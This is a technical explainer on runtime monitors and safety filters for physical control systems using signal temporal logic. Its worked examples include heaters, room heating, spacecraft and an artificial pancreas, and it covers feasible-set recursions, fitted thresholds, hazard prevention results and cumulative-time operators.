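A monitor with a model of the machine can exclude impossible futures. The model is an equation that gives the machine's next state from its present state and the control input. The state is the set of quantities that determine what the machine can do next, such as a temperature, or a position and a speed. Xiang Yin's group at Shanghai Jiao Tong University has developed monitors that use such a model since 2022. In *Online Monitoring of Dynamic Systems for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, Yu, Dong and colleagues (2022) assume that the monitor has this equation and the limits on the inputs, but not the rule by which the controller chooses the inputs. The controller may be a human operator, or software that nobody can formally verify.

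A heater slightly quicker than the last one can reduce its power by at most 0.6 kW per second. After the dip in flow at t = 4, its power has to be below 0.5 kW by t = 7. Working backwards from that deadline gives a power limit for each earlier second.

| t (s) | Seconds left | Power must be below (kW) | Actual power (kW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 | 2.0 |
| 6 | 1 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
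| 7 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.0 |

At t = 4 the heater can still meet the rule, because the fastest possible reduction would bring the power to 0.2 kW by t = 7. At t = 5 the lowest power it can reach by then is 0.8 kW, so no permitted input can satisfy the rule. The monitor therefore raises its alarm at t = 5 instead of t = 7.

A one-second deadline would also raise an alarm at t = 5, but it would cause more false alarms, which using the model avoids. For example, a heater that reduces its power at the full rate is at 1.4 kW at t = 5, below the 1.7 kW limit, so the model-based monitor raises no alarm.

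### Working backwards through a rule

The limits in the table are a simple example of feasible sets. The feasible set at time k, written X(k), contains every state from which at least one sequence of permitted inputs satisfies what remains of the rule. The monitor's designers compute these sets in advance, starting at the end of the rule, where nothing remains to be satisfied and every state is feasible. They then move back one step at a time with an operation often called Pre:

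Pre(S) = all states from which some permitted input leads into the set S in one step.

The rule for obtaining X(k) from X(k+1) depends on the temporal operator that applies at time k. In the table, H, H₁ and H₂ are regions of states, such as "temperature between 20 and 25 °C".

| Part of the rule in force | A state is in X(k) if |
|---|---|
| always in H | it is in H and in Pre(X(k+1)) |
| eventually in H | it is in H and the rest of the rule can still be met from it, or it is in Pre(X(k+1)) |
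| in H₁ until in H₂ | it is in both H₁ and H₂ and the rest of the rule can still be met from it, or it is in H₁ and in Pre(X(k+1)) |

For "eventually" and "until", the second option means postponing the task, so it disappears at the deadline.

The 2022 method handles only rules whose parts apply one after another. Its successor, by Yu, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Model predictive monitoring of dynamical systems for signal temporal logic specifications*, lets the parts overlap in time. A robot may have to visit three places in any order before the same deadline, and what it can still achieve depends on which places it has already visited. The monitor therefore keeps a list I of the parts that remain, and there is a separate feasible set X(k, I) for each list that can occur. The recursion becomes

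X(k, I) = the union, over every possible next list I′, of H(k, I, I′) ∩ Pre(X(k+1, I′)).

Here H(k, I, I′) contains the states at time k that satisfy every "always" part in force and complete exactly the parts that are on I but not on I′. The union covers every way to proceed, including completing a visit now and leaving it for later.

While the machine runs, the monitor reads the state at each step and raises the alarm if the state is not in X(k, I). Otherwise, it removes from the list any parts that this state completes. It does not need to store earlier states, because the list contains everything about the past that still matters.

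### A cold room

One of the case studies in the 2024 paper concerns the heating of a single room. The state x is the room temperature and the input u is the opening of the heater valve, from 0 to 1. With one step per minute, a heater at 55 °C and an outside temperature of 0 °C, the model is

next x = x + 0.06 (0 − x) + 0.08 (55 − x) u.

The rule requires the room to be between 20 and 25 °C at some moment in the first 8 minutes, and throughout minutes 10 to 15:

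eventually[0,8] (20 ≤ x ≤ 25) and always[10,15] (20 ≤ x ≤ 25).

From a temperature of x, the next temperature is 0.86x + 4.4 with the valve fully open and 0.94x with it closed. A room between 20 and 25 °C can always be kept there, so early on only the eight-minute deadline limits which temperatures are feasible. Working backwards from minute 8 with these two expressions gives the range of temperatures from which a room that has not yet been comfortable can still meet the rule.

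| Minute | Lowest feasible temperature (°C) | Highest feasible temperature (°C) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 20.0 | 25.0 |
| 7 | 18.1 | 26.6 |
| 6 | 16.0 | 28.3 |
| 5 | 13.5 | 30.1 |
| 4 | 10.5 | 32.0 |

In one simulation, a room was so cold at minute 4 that the monitor could use its model to determine that the rule could no longer be met. A model-free monitor, which uses only the readings and the rule, would have had to wait until minute 8. The earlier report left four minutes to warn the occupants or bring in another heater.

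Another trace leaves the feasible set at minute 10, and Yu and colleagues present this as a second early warning. But the feasible set at that minute is the comfortable range itself, so a room outside it has already broken the "always" part, and a model-free monitor could report this in the same minute.

Computing the feasible sets for the room took one minute on a desktop computer, but the other case studies took much longer. During operation, the monitor only checks whether the temperature is in a stored set. Yu and colleagues say this takes very little computation but give no measurements.

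| Case | State variables | Offline computing | Alarm | Deadline in the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Room heating | 1 | 1 min | 4 min | 8 min |
| Robot that must visit three regions | 4 | 55 min | 9.5 s and 13.5 s, on two paths | 20 s |
| Wheeled robot that must first reach one of two regions | 3 | 3.3 h | 2.5 s | 4 s |
| Spacecraft approaching another | 4 | 2.1 h | 9.5 min | 30 min |

The spacecraft gained the most warning time. It weighs 500 kg, its thrusters give at most 10 newtons in any direction, and its speed may not exceed 3.5 metres per minute in either direction of motion. For a machine this slow to respond, violation becomes unavoidable long before the deadline. For a machine that can change its state almost instantly, violation becomes unavoidable only at the deadline, so a model gives no earlier warning.

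The model can also reduce the number of readings a monitor needs. *Sleep When Everything Looks Fine* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes a monitor that chooses when to take its next reading. For example, a room that starts at 15 °C can reach at most 19.3 °C by minute 2, which is still below the comfortable range, and cannot by then have become too cold to recover. The monitor can therefore skip the readings at minutes 1 and 2. By minute 3 the room could have reached the comfortable range, so the monitor must take a reading.

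### Why nested operators were harder

A list of unfinished parts is enough for the cold room example because each part is either done or not done. It is not enough for a rule such as "always[0,10] eventually[0,5] the room is comfortable", in which every minute from 0 to 10 starts its own five-minute deadline. A comfortable reading at minute 3 meets the deadlines that started at minutes 0 to 3 but none of the later ones. The inner "eventually" is then only partly done, so the monitor must record the starting times for which it has been satisfied.

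Han, Li and Yin (2026), in *Model predictive online monitoring of dynamical systems for nested signal temporal logic*, replace the list with a record for each region named in the rule. For each relevant time, the record holds 1 if the state was in the region, 0 if it was not, and "?" if that time has not yet come. Each new reading replaces one question mark. The monitor combines these entries through the formula's syntax tree, from the regions up to the root, to determine which demands remain open. The backward recursion is the same as before, except that there is one feasible set for each possible record instead of each list.

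In their example, two temperature traces are identical until minute 13, when one leaves the feasible set. The monitor raises the alarm then, at most two minutes before the rule's last deadline at minute 15.

The records make the preparation require much more computation. With one region, there can be up to 2^k records at minute k, or 32,768 at minute 15. In the worst case, the computation grows exponentially with the number of regions multiplied by the length of the horizon. For rules without nesting, it grows exponentially with the number of parts but not with the horizon. Much of this record can be unnecessary. For the room, it would be enough to record the number of minutes since it was last comfortable. Han and colleagues name simplifying the syntax tree as future work.

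The heater rule is also nested. It falls just outside the rules that Han and colleagues allow, because they join timed parts only with "and", while the heater's "if … then" contains an "eventually". An engineer can avoid this by adding to the state a counter of the seconds since the oldest unanswered drop in flow. The rule then becomes a plain "always" condition on the counter and the power, and the limits of 2.3, 1.7, 1.1 and 0.5 kW define its feasible sets.

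### What each alarm justifies

A state is feasible if some input can still satisfy the specification, whether or not the controller will choose that input. At t = 4 the heater's state is feasible, but its controller holds the power at 2 kW for one more second and then lowers it by only 0.5 kW per second. A monitor with a model of this controller could simulate it at t = 4, predict that the power would still be 1.0 kW at t = 7, and raise an alarm while a faster reduction could still meet the deadline.

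| Condition for the alarm | Alarm in the heater example | Response it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| The deadline has passed | t = 7 | Deal with the consequences |
| No permitted input can meet the deadline | t = 5 | Deal with the consequences, two seconds sooner |
| The present controller will miss the deadline | t = 4 | Take control and cut the power at the full rate |
| Some permitted input could break the rule | t = 0 | None, because this is true of almost any working machine |

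The condition in the last row can also be reversed. If every permitted input satisfies the rule, the monitor can confirm success early and stop. Yu and colleagues compute the sets for this case by requiring every input, not just one, to lead into the next set. These sets are usually small or empty. In the cold-room study, the monitor could confirm success only at minute 14, one minute before the end, when a temperature between about 21.3 and 24.0 °C guaranteed a comfortable last minute at any valve setting.

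An alarm raised when violation becomes unavoidable is too late to prevent the violation, but it may be early enough to prevent the hazard. If the heater's valve jams while the power is 2 kW, using the model means the alarm comes one second after the flow stops instead of three. The water takes nearly a minute and a half to boil, so the extra two seconds hardly matter, and an operator can cut the electricity in either case. The harmless dip still causes a false alarm, which now comes sooner.

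Preventing the violation requires checking one step earlier, before the command takes effect. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2021 tutorial on protective mechanisms placed between a controller and a machine, describes two ways to do this. An explicit monitor uses a safe set computed in advance. An implicit monitor simulates a backup controller to check that it could still keep the machine safe. The mechanism can then switch to the backup or change the original command as little as necessary.

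### Changing the command

Baird and Coogan (2023), in *Runtime Assurance from Signal Temporal Logic Safety Specifications*, apply the approach of minimal changes to STL rules. At every time step t, the ordinary controller proposes an input û(t). Their filter searches for a plan of N inputs, u(t) to u(t+N−1), that makes the difference between û(t) and u(t) as small as possible under three constraints:

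- the planned states obey the model;
- the robustness of the rule is at least zero at every evaluation time from t−h to t+N−b, where h is the rule's horizon;
- the last b states of the plan lie in a persistently safe set.

The filter sends only u(t) to the machine and solves the problem again at the next step. If the proposed input is harmless, the filter passes it unchanged.

The robustness constraint includes the past because earlier requirements may still be pending. If the flow dipped two seconds ago, the heater has one second left to respond, and a plan based on applying the rule only from the present onwards would not account for this deadline.

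Each plan must end in the persistently safe set, from which a known control strategy can satisfy the rule forever. Without this constraint, a plan could satisfy the rule up to its last step but leave the machine in a state from which the next step has no solution. If the model is correct and the initial state allows a first solution, the constraint ensures that the filter always has a valid plan, because it can extend the remainder of the old plan by one step of the known strategy. For the heater, all states with power below 0.5 kW form a persistently safe set, because the rule holds there at any flow.

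Baird and Coogan tested the filter on a simulated object moving along a line. Its state is position and speed, and its input is an acceleration between −1 and 1. The rule adapts one that Dokhanchi and colleagues used for the air-to-fuel ratio of an engine. The position y should stay between 0.9 and 1.1. It may leave this range for up to two seconds if it then returns for at least two:

if y is out of range, then eventually[0,2] always[0,2] y is in range.

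To obtain a persistently safe set, they started with all states in the range and again used the Pre operation, repeatedly removing states from which no acceleration could keep the object inside.

The ordinary controller in the first test commanded constant full acceleration, which would have sent the object away for good. The filter let the object go from 1.1 to 2.1, kept it there for two seconds, and brought it back to 1.1 for two seconds. This satisfied the rule, although the object went eleven times as far from the target of 1 as the normal range allows. The rule limits how long each excursion lasts but not how far it goes, and a filter that changes commands as little as possible will allow any excursion the rule permits. Baird and Coogan then added a requirement that y never exceed 1.3 again once two seconds have passed since it first reached 1.3. With a gentler, wave-shaped input, the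 filtered object exceeded 1.3 once, for less than two seconds.

On a laptop, each step took about 0.01 seconds to compute with one-second time steps, and 0.04 to 0.05 seconds with quarter-second time steps. Both are fast enough for the simulated object. However, the filter has to solve a mixed-integer program, an optimisation that includes yes-or-no choices, such as when the object should return. These programs can become exponentially harder to solve as the number of choices grows, and Baird and Coogan note that this limits the method to short horizons and fairly simple rules.

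A controller can always keep a satisfying future available and still never satisfy the rule. Sharpless and colleagues (2026), in *Value Functions for Temporal Logic*, analyse a filter that replaces an action only if no satisfying future would remain after it. In their example, a machine with two states, 0 and 1, must eventually reach state 1 and can do so in one step at any time. If the controller chooses state 0 forever, success always remains possible, so the filter never intervenes and the machine never reaches state 1. They prove that the filter guarantees the rule if every "eventually" and "until" has a deadline, because the controller then cannot postpone success forever.

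In another experiment, So and colleagues flew a small drone that had to reach a work area within 50 steps, fetch a key before passing through doors, visit two other places repeatedly and avoid obstacles. Its ordinary controller steered it only toward the work area. The drone completed the task with a filter that covered all these requirements, but crashed or became trapped with no filter or with one that covered only obstacles.

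### When the model is wrong

Han and colleagues proved that their monitor gives no false alarms and misses no violations, where a violation means breaking the rule as written. The proof requires an exact model and exact feasible sets, but for most machines engineers can only approximate the sets. If the computed set is too large, the monitor can miss the moment when a violation becomes unavoidable. If it is too small, the monitor can raise an alarm while the machine could still avoid the violation. Yu and colleagues recommend the smaller set for safety-critical machines and used it in three of their four case studies.

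Errors in the model affect a filter more severely than a monitor. Suppose the heater's power can fall by only 0.55 kW per second, but the model assumes 0.6. The monitor still correctly raises its alarm at t = 5. If the controller tries to hold 2 kW, a filter acting at t = 4 first lowers the power to just under 1.7 kW, the smallest change its model permits. The power must then fall by 0.6 kW in each of the next two seconds, but it falls by only 0.55, so it is about 0.6 kW at the deadline and violates the rule. The filter makes the smallest possible change at each step, which leaves no spare time to make up for the error. Reducing the power at the full rate from t = 4 would have brought it to 0.35 kW by the deadline.

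The monitor and the filter must also make opposite assumptions when the heater's rate is uncertain. If engineers know only that the rate is between 0.55 and 0.65 kW per second, the monitor can report a violation as unavoidable only if even the fastest heater would miss the deadline. With two seconds left, that requires a power of at least 1.8 kW. The filter must assume the slowest heater and keep the power below 1.6 kW. Between these values, the range of possible rates is too wide to tell whether the rule can still be met.

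At t = 6, the filter in this example also has no plan that satisfies the constraints, because the power is about 1.15 kW and the model's limit is 1.1 kW. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, concludes that a safety filter needs a fallback for such failures, as well as recent state estimates with justified error bounds. The heater's fallback could be to cut the power as fast as possible.

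Disturbances are influences that the controller does not choose. The heater's flow is one if other people in the building can open and close taps. Baird and Coogan's model contains no disturbances, and they leave bounded uncertainty to future work. If the heater runs at 3 kW and the flow suddenly stops, the power can fall only to 1.2 kW within three seconds, so no filter can meet the rule. The only way to prevent this is to keep the power below 2.3 kW at all times, which rules out almost a quarter of the heater's range. To account for disturbances in the recursion, Pre must contain only states from which some input leads into the next set whatever the disturbance is.

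Yu and colleagues suggest that, when the controller is known, the unknown inputs in their method can represent disturbances instead. The alarm then sounds only when no possible disturbance could prevent a violation of the rule. For a heater with a jammed valve, the alarm would stay silent as long as someone could still repair the valve in time.

Planning for every possible disturbance can be too cautious, and a bound on the worst case may not exist. In *pacSTL*, Krasowski, Dietrich and colleagues (2025) instead use a set of future states that contains the true state with a chosen probability. They calculate the lowest and highest margins of each predicate over this set and combine them into a robustness interval for the rule. *Staying on Spec* (2026) applies this method to ships, using disturbances measured in experiments, and reports more reliable monitoring in waves than with ordinary STL.

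The number of state variables limits all methods that compute feasible sets in advance. Han and colleagues divide the range of each variable into a grid. With 100 points per variable, the cold room needs 100 points, a spacecraft with four variables needs 100 million, and a machine with six needs a trillion. *Physical AI* describes the same exponential growth in Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a widely used way to compute safe sets, and warns that approximations that avoid this growth may weaken the guarantee. Baird and Coogan's filter plans from the present state alone, so it doesn't need a table of all states, but it still needs a persistently safe set. Their example has two state variables and a linear model, for which standard methods can compute that set exactly.

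## An insulin pump: rules that name the command likely to cause harm later

The monitors in the last section need an equation that gives the machine's next state. Nobody has an exact one for a person with diabetes, because people respond differently to the same dose of insulin and one person's response changes over time. In *Data-driven Design of Context-aware Monitors for Hazard Prediction in Artificial Pancreas Systems*, Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues (2021) built a monitor from two weaker kinds of knowledge. Medical experts can list the situations in which a command is dangerous, even if they can't say at what values the danger begins. The researchers then used simulated patients to find those values.

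An artificial pancreas treats type 1 diabetes, a disease in which the body makes little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. A sensor measures glucose every five minutes, a controller calculates a dose, and a pump delivers it. Too much insulin makes glucose fall below 70 mg/dL (hypoglycaemia), which can lead to seizures, loss of consciousness and death. Too little lets it rise above 180 mg/dL (hyperglycaemia), which damages tissue and in extreme cases also kills.

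Insulin acts most strongly 60 to 90 minutes after delivery, and the pump cannot remove it. An alarm that sounds when glucose falls below 70 therefore comes long after the command that caused the fall. The monitor instead checks each command before it reaches the pump. It uses only the sensor readings and the commands, so it works the same way whether a bad command comes from a software fault or from an attacker.

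### One signal for a history of doses

Whether the next dose is safe depends on how much of the earlier doses is still at work. This quantity is insulin on board (IOB), the delivered insulin that has yet to act. No sensor measures it, so the monitor calculates it from the record of doses. Zhou, Ahmed and colleagues, in *Hybrid Knowledge and Data Driven Synthesis of Runtime Monitors for Cyber-Physical Systems*, the journal version of the study, give the formula. For the first 75 minutes, the fraction of a dose that remains after a minutes is

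1 − k (z² − z), where z = a/5 + 1.

A second curve applies from 75 minutes, when 55.6% of the dose remains, and falls to zero. The two curves meet if k is about 0.00185.

Suppose the pump delivered 1 unit an hour ago, 0.5 units half an hour ago and 0.2 units just now. The remaining fractions are 0.71, 0.92 and 1, so the insulin on board is 0.71 + 0.46 + 0.20 = 1.37 units. A predicate can compare this total with a threshold, although STL cannot add up the doses itself. The counter in the heater rule likewise turned the relevant part of the past into a present value, which allowed the rule to be a plain "always" condition.

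### From hazard analysis to twelve rules

Zhou and colleagues started from STAMP, an accident model that treats safety as a problem of control, in which a command is safe or unsafe only in a given context. Their analysis has four steps:

1. Name the accidents and the hazards that lead to them. Here the hazards are too much insulin and too little.
2. Choose the quantities that matter, which are glucose, insulin on board and the rate of change of each.
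3. Combine the possible ranges of these quantities with each of the four commands: increase, decrease, stop or keep the insulin rate.
4. Mark every combination that could lead to a hazard.

The first two steps need experts, but a program can do the third, and simulation can help with the fourth. A command counts as unsafe if it moves the patient towards a hazard that occurs while the command still has an effect. The exact thresholds can remain open at this stage. The result is twelve rules, which the table groups by context.

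| Glucose | Insulin on board | Forbidden command | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| above target, rising | below threshold, falling or steady | decrease | too little insulin |
| above target, rising | below threshold, falling or steady | keep | too little insulin |
| above target, falling | below threshold, any trend | decrease | too little insulin |
| above target | below threshold | stop | too little insulin |
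| below target, falling | above threshold, any trend | increase | too much insulin |
| below target, falling | above threshold, rising or steady | keep | too much insulin |
| below a low threshold | any | anything except stop | too much insulin |

The first of the twelve rules reads

always ( if glucose > target and glucose is rising and IOB is falling and IOB < β₁, then not "decrease" ),

where β₁ is the unknown threshold. Take a target of 120 mg/dL and a β₁ of 1.5 units, both chosen for illustration. Glucose is at 150 and rising, and the insulin on board is at 1.37 units and falling. If the controller now lowers the dose, the monitor raises an alarm, although glucose is still 30 mg/dL below the upper limit and the new dose may be an ordinary one. With 2 units on board, the same command would pass, because the insulin already delivered may be enough.

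In their 2021 form, none of the twelve rules contains a deadline. Each forbids a command in a given context, so a monitor can check it from a single reading. The journal version writes the rules as predictions, in which the context and the command together imply that the hazard follows within a time T. To check a prediction, a monitor would have to wait for the outcome, as with the heater's deadline. The 2021 rules can give early warning because they encode the experts' belief that the command leads to harm in that context. The logic cannot correct for a mistaken belief or a gap in the list of contexts.

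### Fitting the thresholds

To set β₁, Zhou and colleagues injected faults into the controller's software and used the runs that ended in a hazard. For the first rule, they used the moments when the controller decreased the insulin in the given context and glucose later rose too high. Each moment has a margin r = β₁ − IOB, the robustness of the predicate "IOB < β₁". The best margin is small and positive. If r is negative, the rule would have missed the dangerous command. If r is large and positive, the threshold is higher than this case requires, and the rule will also flag harmless commands.

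The fitting method therefore looks for the threshold with the lowest average value of the loss

e^(−r) + r − 1/(1 + e^(−2r)).

| Margin r | −2 | −1 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss | 5.37 | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 1.15 |

The exponential term penalizes misses heavily, while the loss for excess margin grows only in proportion to the margin. An ordinary squared error gives −1 and +1 the same penalty, so the fitted threshold can end up slightly on the wrong side of some dangerous cases. The journal version has r in place of the 1 in the last denominator, which moves the minimum from about 0.5 to about 0.3 but keeps the loss asymmetric. In both versions, the fit depends on units, as robustness does. A margin of 0.5 is half a unit of insulin for one rule and a negligible 0.5 mg/dL of glucose for another.

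A standard optimisation routine then uses the slope of the loss to find its minimum. In 50 trial runs with one simulated patient, this took 0.02 seconds on average, compared with 21.79 seconds for TeLEx, an earlier tool for learning STL thresholds. This method learns only the thresholds from the data, while other methods also learn the form of the rules.

### The simulated nights and the scoring

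The team paired two controllers with two simulators. OpenAPS, open-source software that people with diabetes use, controlled ten patient models in the Glucosym simulator, which draws on data from real adults. Basal-Bolus controlled ten virtual patients in the UVA-Padova simulator, which the US Food and Drug Administration accepts for testing before clinical trials. Each run simulated a night of about 12 hours in which the patient sleeps after dinner and eats nothing more. The faults set the insulin to zero, froze a value, pushed it to its maximum or minimum, or added an error, each for a limited period. Each patient had 882 faulty runs, for a total of 8,820 on each simulator.

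To label hazards, Zhou and colleagues used a risk index from diabetes research. It assigns each glucose reading the value

10 × (1.509 × ((ln BG)^1.084 − 5.381))²,

where BG is the reading in mg/dL. The value is zero at about 112.5 mg/dL and 7.7 at both 70 and 180, so it puts low and high glucose on one scale. A stretch of readings, such as an hour, counts as hazardous if the average risk passes 5 on the low side or 9 on the high side and is still rising. A steady hour at about 77 or 187 mg/dL would reach these limits. The hazard is thus a state of high risk, which usually comes well before a seizure or other injury.

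The faulty runs ended in a hazard 33.9% of the time on Glucosym and 39.3% of the time on UVA-Padova. Among the ten Glucosym patients, the rate ranged from 6.7% to 92.4%, so whether a fault leads to a hazard depends partly on the patient.

The time to hazard runs from the start of the fault to the hazard. The lead time, which these papers call reaction time, runs from the alarm to the hazard. If a fault begins at 22:00, the alarm sounds at 23:00 and the hazard occurs at 01:00, the time to hazard is three hours and the lead time is two hours. With OpenAPS, the average time to hazard was about three hours. In 7.1% of the hazardous runs, the time to hazard was negative because the controller had brought the patient into danger before any fault began.

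An alarm that sounds two hours before a hazard looks false at the time, so Zhou and colleagues scored alarms using a tolerance window. An alarm is correct if a hazard occurs within the window that follows, and false otherwise. A hazard with no alarm in the window before it is a miss. The researchers summarised the counts in the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of hazards that the monitor detects, and equals 1 only if both are perfect. They also split each run at the start of the fault and scored each part as a whole, so a single false alarm makes a safe part count as an error.

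### How accurate and how early

| Monitor | F1 per reading, Glucosym | F1 per reading, UVA-Padova | False alarm rate per run, Glucosym | False alarm rate per run, UVA-Padova |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twelve rules, fitted thresholds | 0.97 | 0.98 | 12% | 10% |
| Twelve rules, thresholds not fitted | 0.84 | 0.87 | – | – |
| One-step forecast from a body model | 0.73 | 0.96 | – | – |
| Fixed medical guidelines | 0.73 | 0.41 | – | – |
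| Decision tree | 0.81 | 0.62 | 56% | nearly 100% |
| Simple neural network | 0.86 | 0.67 | 25% | 12% |
| Recurrent neural network | 0.88 | 0.94 | 24% | 17% |

The fitted rules gave about two hours of lead time on average. They had the highest F1 on both simulators, in good part because their thresholds were fitted. The false alarm rate was 1% or lower per reading. A pump takes 288 readings a day, so even 1% could mean almost three false alarms daily, though they may come in clusters. When counted per run, about one safe stretch in nine contained a false alarm.

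A monitor can have a high F1 score and still warn late. The one-step forecast monitor uses a model of the body to predict glucose five minutes ahead and raises an alarm if the prediction falls outside the range from 70 to 180. On UVA-Padova, its F1 score of 0.96 was almost as high as that of the rules, but its warning came at least 1.6 hours later on average.

The three learned monitors warned earliest, about 40 minutes ahead of the rules on average, and the decision tree was the earliest of the three. But the tree also raised an alarm in 3,263 safe runs on Glucosym and 5,438 on UVA-Padova. Frequent false alarms lengthen the measured lead time without adding information, because a monitor that alarms constantly will always have alarmed long before any hazard, so lead times are comparable only between monitors with similar false alarm rates.

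### Why the earliest warning did not prevent the most harm

Zhou and colleagues then let the alarms change the dose. If the monitor predicted too much insulin, the pump stopped. If it predicted too little, the pump delivered a fixed maximum dose. They used the same correction for every monitor, and it continued until the patient was back in a safe state.

| Monitor | Hazards prevented | New hazards caused |
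|---|---|---|
| Twelve rules, fitted thresholds | 54.0% | 8 |
| Decision tree | 40.3% | 227 |
| Simple neural network | 39.0% | 177 |
| One-step forecast | 4.3% | 123 |

The forecast prevented almost no hazards, because its corrections started too late to take effect. The decision tree left the most time for a correction but still did worse than the rules. Each of its false alarms withheld insulin the patient needed or added a large dose the patient did not need, and the effect lasted for hours. The tree also classifies a command only as safe or unsafe, while the correction depends on which hazard is coming. When Zhou and colleagues retrained the learned monitors to distinguish the two hazards, the monitors' miss rates rose by at least 14.3%. Each rule applies to a single hazard, so the rules need no training to distinguish them.

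The rules, too, failed to prevent almost half of the hazards. One reason is that the system has only an insulin pump. If too much insulin is already in the body, the pump can stop adding more but cannot remove any or raise glucose directly. Most of the hazards on Glucosym involved too much insulin.

The other reason is the fixed dose, since a rule gives the direction of the correction but not its size. *KnowSafe* (Zhou, Kouzel and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that also calculates the size. Two neural networks forecast glucose, one for the next half hour and one for the next two hours. Their training penalises forecasts that are unlikely in a real body, such as a fall of more than 5 mg/dL in five minutes. If a forecast enters the unsafe range, a planning algorithm searches for a smooth path of glucose values back to the target. A third network then converts this path into doses. Its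 training penalises doses that contradict a set of STL rules for corrections, for example that the pump must increase insulin within a set time after glucose is high and rising with little insulin on board.

KnowSafe prevented 92.8% of hazards in 6,545 dangerous runs, while a system that used the rules alone prevented 50.9%. These figures are not directly comparable with the 54% above, because here a hazard means any glucose value outside 70 to 180. A system with neural networks but no medical rules had about the same lead time as KnowSafe but prevented only 52.7%, so KnowSafe's advantage over it came from better corrections.

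A single neural network had the longest lead time in this comparison. It replaces the controller's dose whenever the two disagree for long enough. It prevented 85.4% of hazards. Of the 11,095 safe runs, it intervened in 96.9% and caused a new hazard in 21.3%, while KnowSafe intervened in 5.4% and caused none. Real nights are mostly safe, so the results on safe runs matter more than the prevention rate. If 10 nights in 1,000 had a fault that would end in a hazard, the single network would prevent eight or nine hazards and cause more than 200.

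### The revised figures and the individual patient

The journal version repeats the 2021 experiments with a monitor that now evaluates about half an hour of commands together, because one wrong dose seldom does harm in a system this slow. F1 is now 0.96 on Glucosym and 0.97 on UVA-Padova, and the false alarm rate per run falls to 10% and 6%. The average lead time falls from two hours to about 100 minutes. This is still longer than the 60 to 90 minutes insulin needs to reach its strongest effect, but it leaves little time for a patient who has to wake up and respond.

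Zhou and colleagues also trained a neural network to estimate the time between an alarm and the hazard. The estimates were off by 45 minutes on average, which is too rough for scheduling a correction. They were more useful for filtering out false alarms. When the monitor discarded alarms whose estimated hazard was unusually far away, the false alarm rate fell by 62% on Glucosym and 44% on UVA-Padova.

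All these results depend on thresholds fitted to the individual patient. When the team fitted common thresholds to 70% of the patients and tested them on the others, F1 fell from 0.96 to 0.89, and the false alarm and miss rates both rose to 8%. In the 2021 study, the miss rates for three patients rose more, from at most 2% to between 21% and 28%.

Fitting thresholds to individuals is hard with real patients, because the best thresholds come from nights on which the pump failed, and nobody can inject faults into a patient's pump. Thresholds from fault-free data are easy to obtain, but in the journal version they missed 27% of hazards, compared with 2% for thresholds from faulty data. A clinic would need to simulate each patient, and the simulation's accuracy would limit the quality of the thresholds.

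### Meals, sensors and missing rules

The simulated patients never eat during a run. Meals are among the hardest things for an artificial pancreas to handle because they raise glucose quickly and by amounts the controller can only estimate. After a meal, glucose is often above target and rising, which is when the first rule applies. Thresholds based on nights without meals may then produce more false alarms, and the simulations cannot show how many. KnowSafe's tests also leave out meals and exercise.

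The journal version includes one test on real data, from a six-month clinical trial of a commercial system with 168 patients. On these records, the fitted rules reached an F1 of 0.86, noticeably lower than in simulation, and predicted 99.5% of the episodes of very low or very high glucose. Recorded data cannot show how a patient's glucose would have responded to a different dose, so this test evaluates only the warnings, and all the evidence that corrections prevent harm comes from simulation.

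Zhou and colleagues assume that the glucose readings are correct or protected by another mechanism. Suppose the true value is 80 mg/dL but the sensor shows 150 and rising, and the controller decreases the insulin for some other reason. That command would be right, but the first rule would forbid it, and the correction would be a maximum dose for a patient whose glucose is already near the lower limit.

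In *KnowSafe*, Zhou and colleagues tested attacks on the sensor after adding a detector that compares readings with predictions and a method that reconstructs glucose values from older, trusted data. The share of hazards prevented fell from 92.8% to 88.7%. *Robustness Testing of Data and Knowledge Driven Anomaly Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) covers smaller disturbances, including random noise and changes designed to mislead a neural network. Training such monitors with medical knowledge reduced the resulting errors by up to 54.2% on average.

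It is harder to test whether the rules cover every dangerous situation. In the journal version, simulated attackers who knew all the rules and thresholds tampered with the controller only while no rule's context applied. They caused no hazards, which suggests that the twelve rules cover the dangerous situations in these simulators. An attacker who found a dangerous context the experts had overlooked could exploit it without setting off an alarm.

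### Limits on total time

The twelve rules apply to each command as it comes, but doctors also assess a patient's glucose over a whole day. *Cumulative-Time Signal Temporal Logic* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses three daily targets: glucose should be below 70 mg/dL for less than 4% of 24 hours, above 180 for less than 25%, and between the two for at least 70%. The second target allows a total of just under 360 minutes above 180, in one spell or in many.

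"Always" and "eventually" cannot add up separate spells. Chen and colleagues conclude that STL cannot express such totals. With a finite number of samples, an engineer could in principle list every combination of moments that reaches the limit. But for 72 of the 288 readings in a day, there are more than 10⁶⁰ combinations. They therefore add one operator to the language:

C[a,b]^τ φ: the statement φ holds for a total of at least τ between a and b.

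Negating a lower limit on total time gives an upper limit. "Above 180 for less than 360 minutes" becomes "not (above 180 for a total of at least 360 minutes)". The operator is also useful for other actuators. For instance, an electrical standard for small power sources allows the voltage to exceed 1.7 times its nominal peak for at most 1.6 milliseconds in any minute.

Robustness needs a new definition for this operator. If φ must hold at three or more readings, the robustness is the third-largest margin. Suppose at least three of five glucose readings must be below 180 mg/dL, and the readings are 150, 170, 190, 160 and 200. The margins are 30, 10, −10, 20 and −20, so the robustness is 10. Every reading could be almost 10 mg/dL higher and three would still be below the limit.

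The monitor can also compute a robustness interval here, using this ranking instead of the minimum or maximum. It keeps the largest margins in one group and the rest in another, and moves values between them as the window advances, so it doesn't have to sort the whole day's margins again at each sample.

In one simulated day, glucose exceeded 180 in three spells of 170, 130 and 80 minutes. A rule that forbids any single spell longer than three hours would have accepted all of them. The total was 300 minutes after the second spell and passed 360 during the third. Because no later reading could reduce the total, the upper end of the interval became negative at about 20:55, some three hours before the end of the day.

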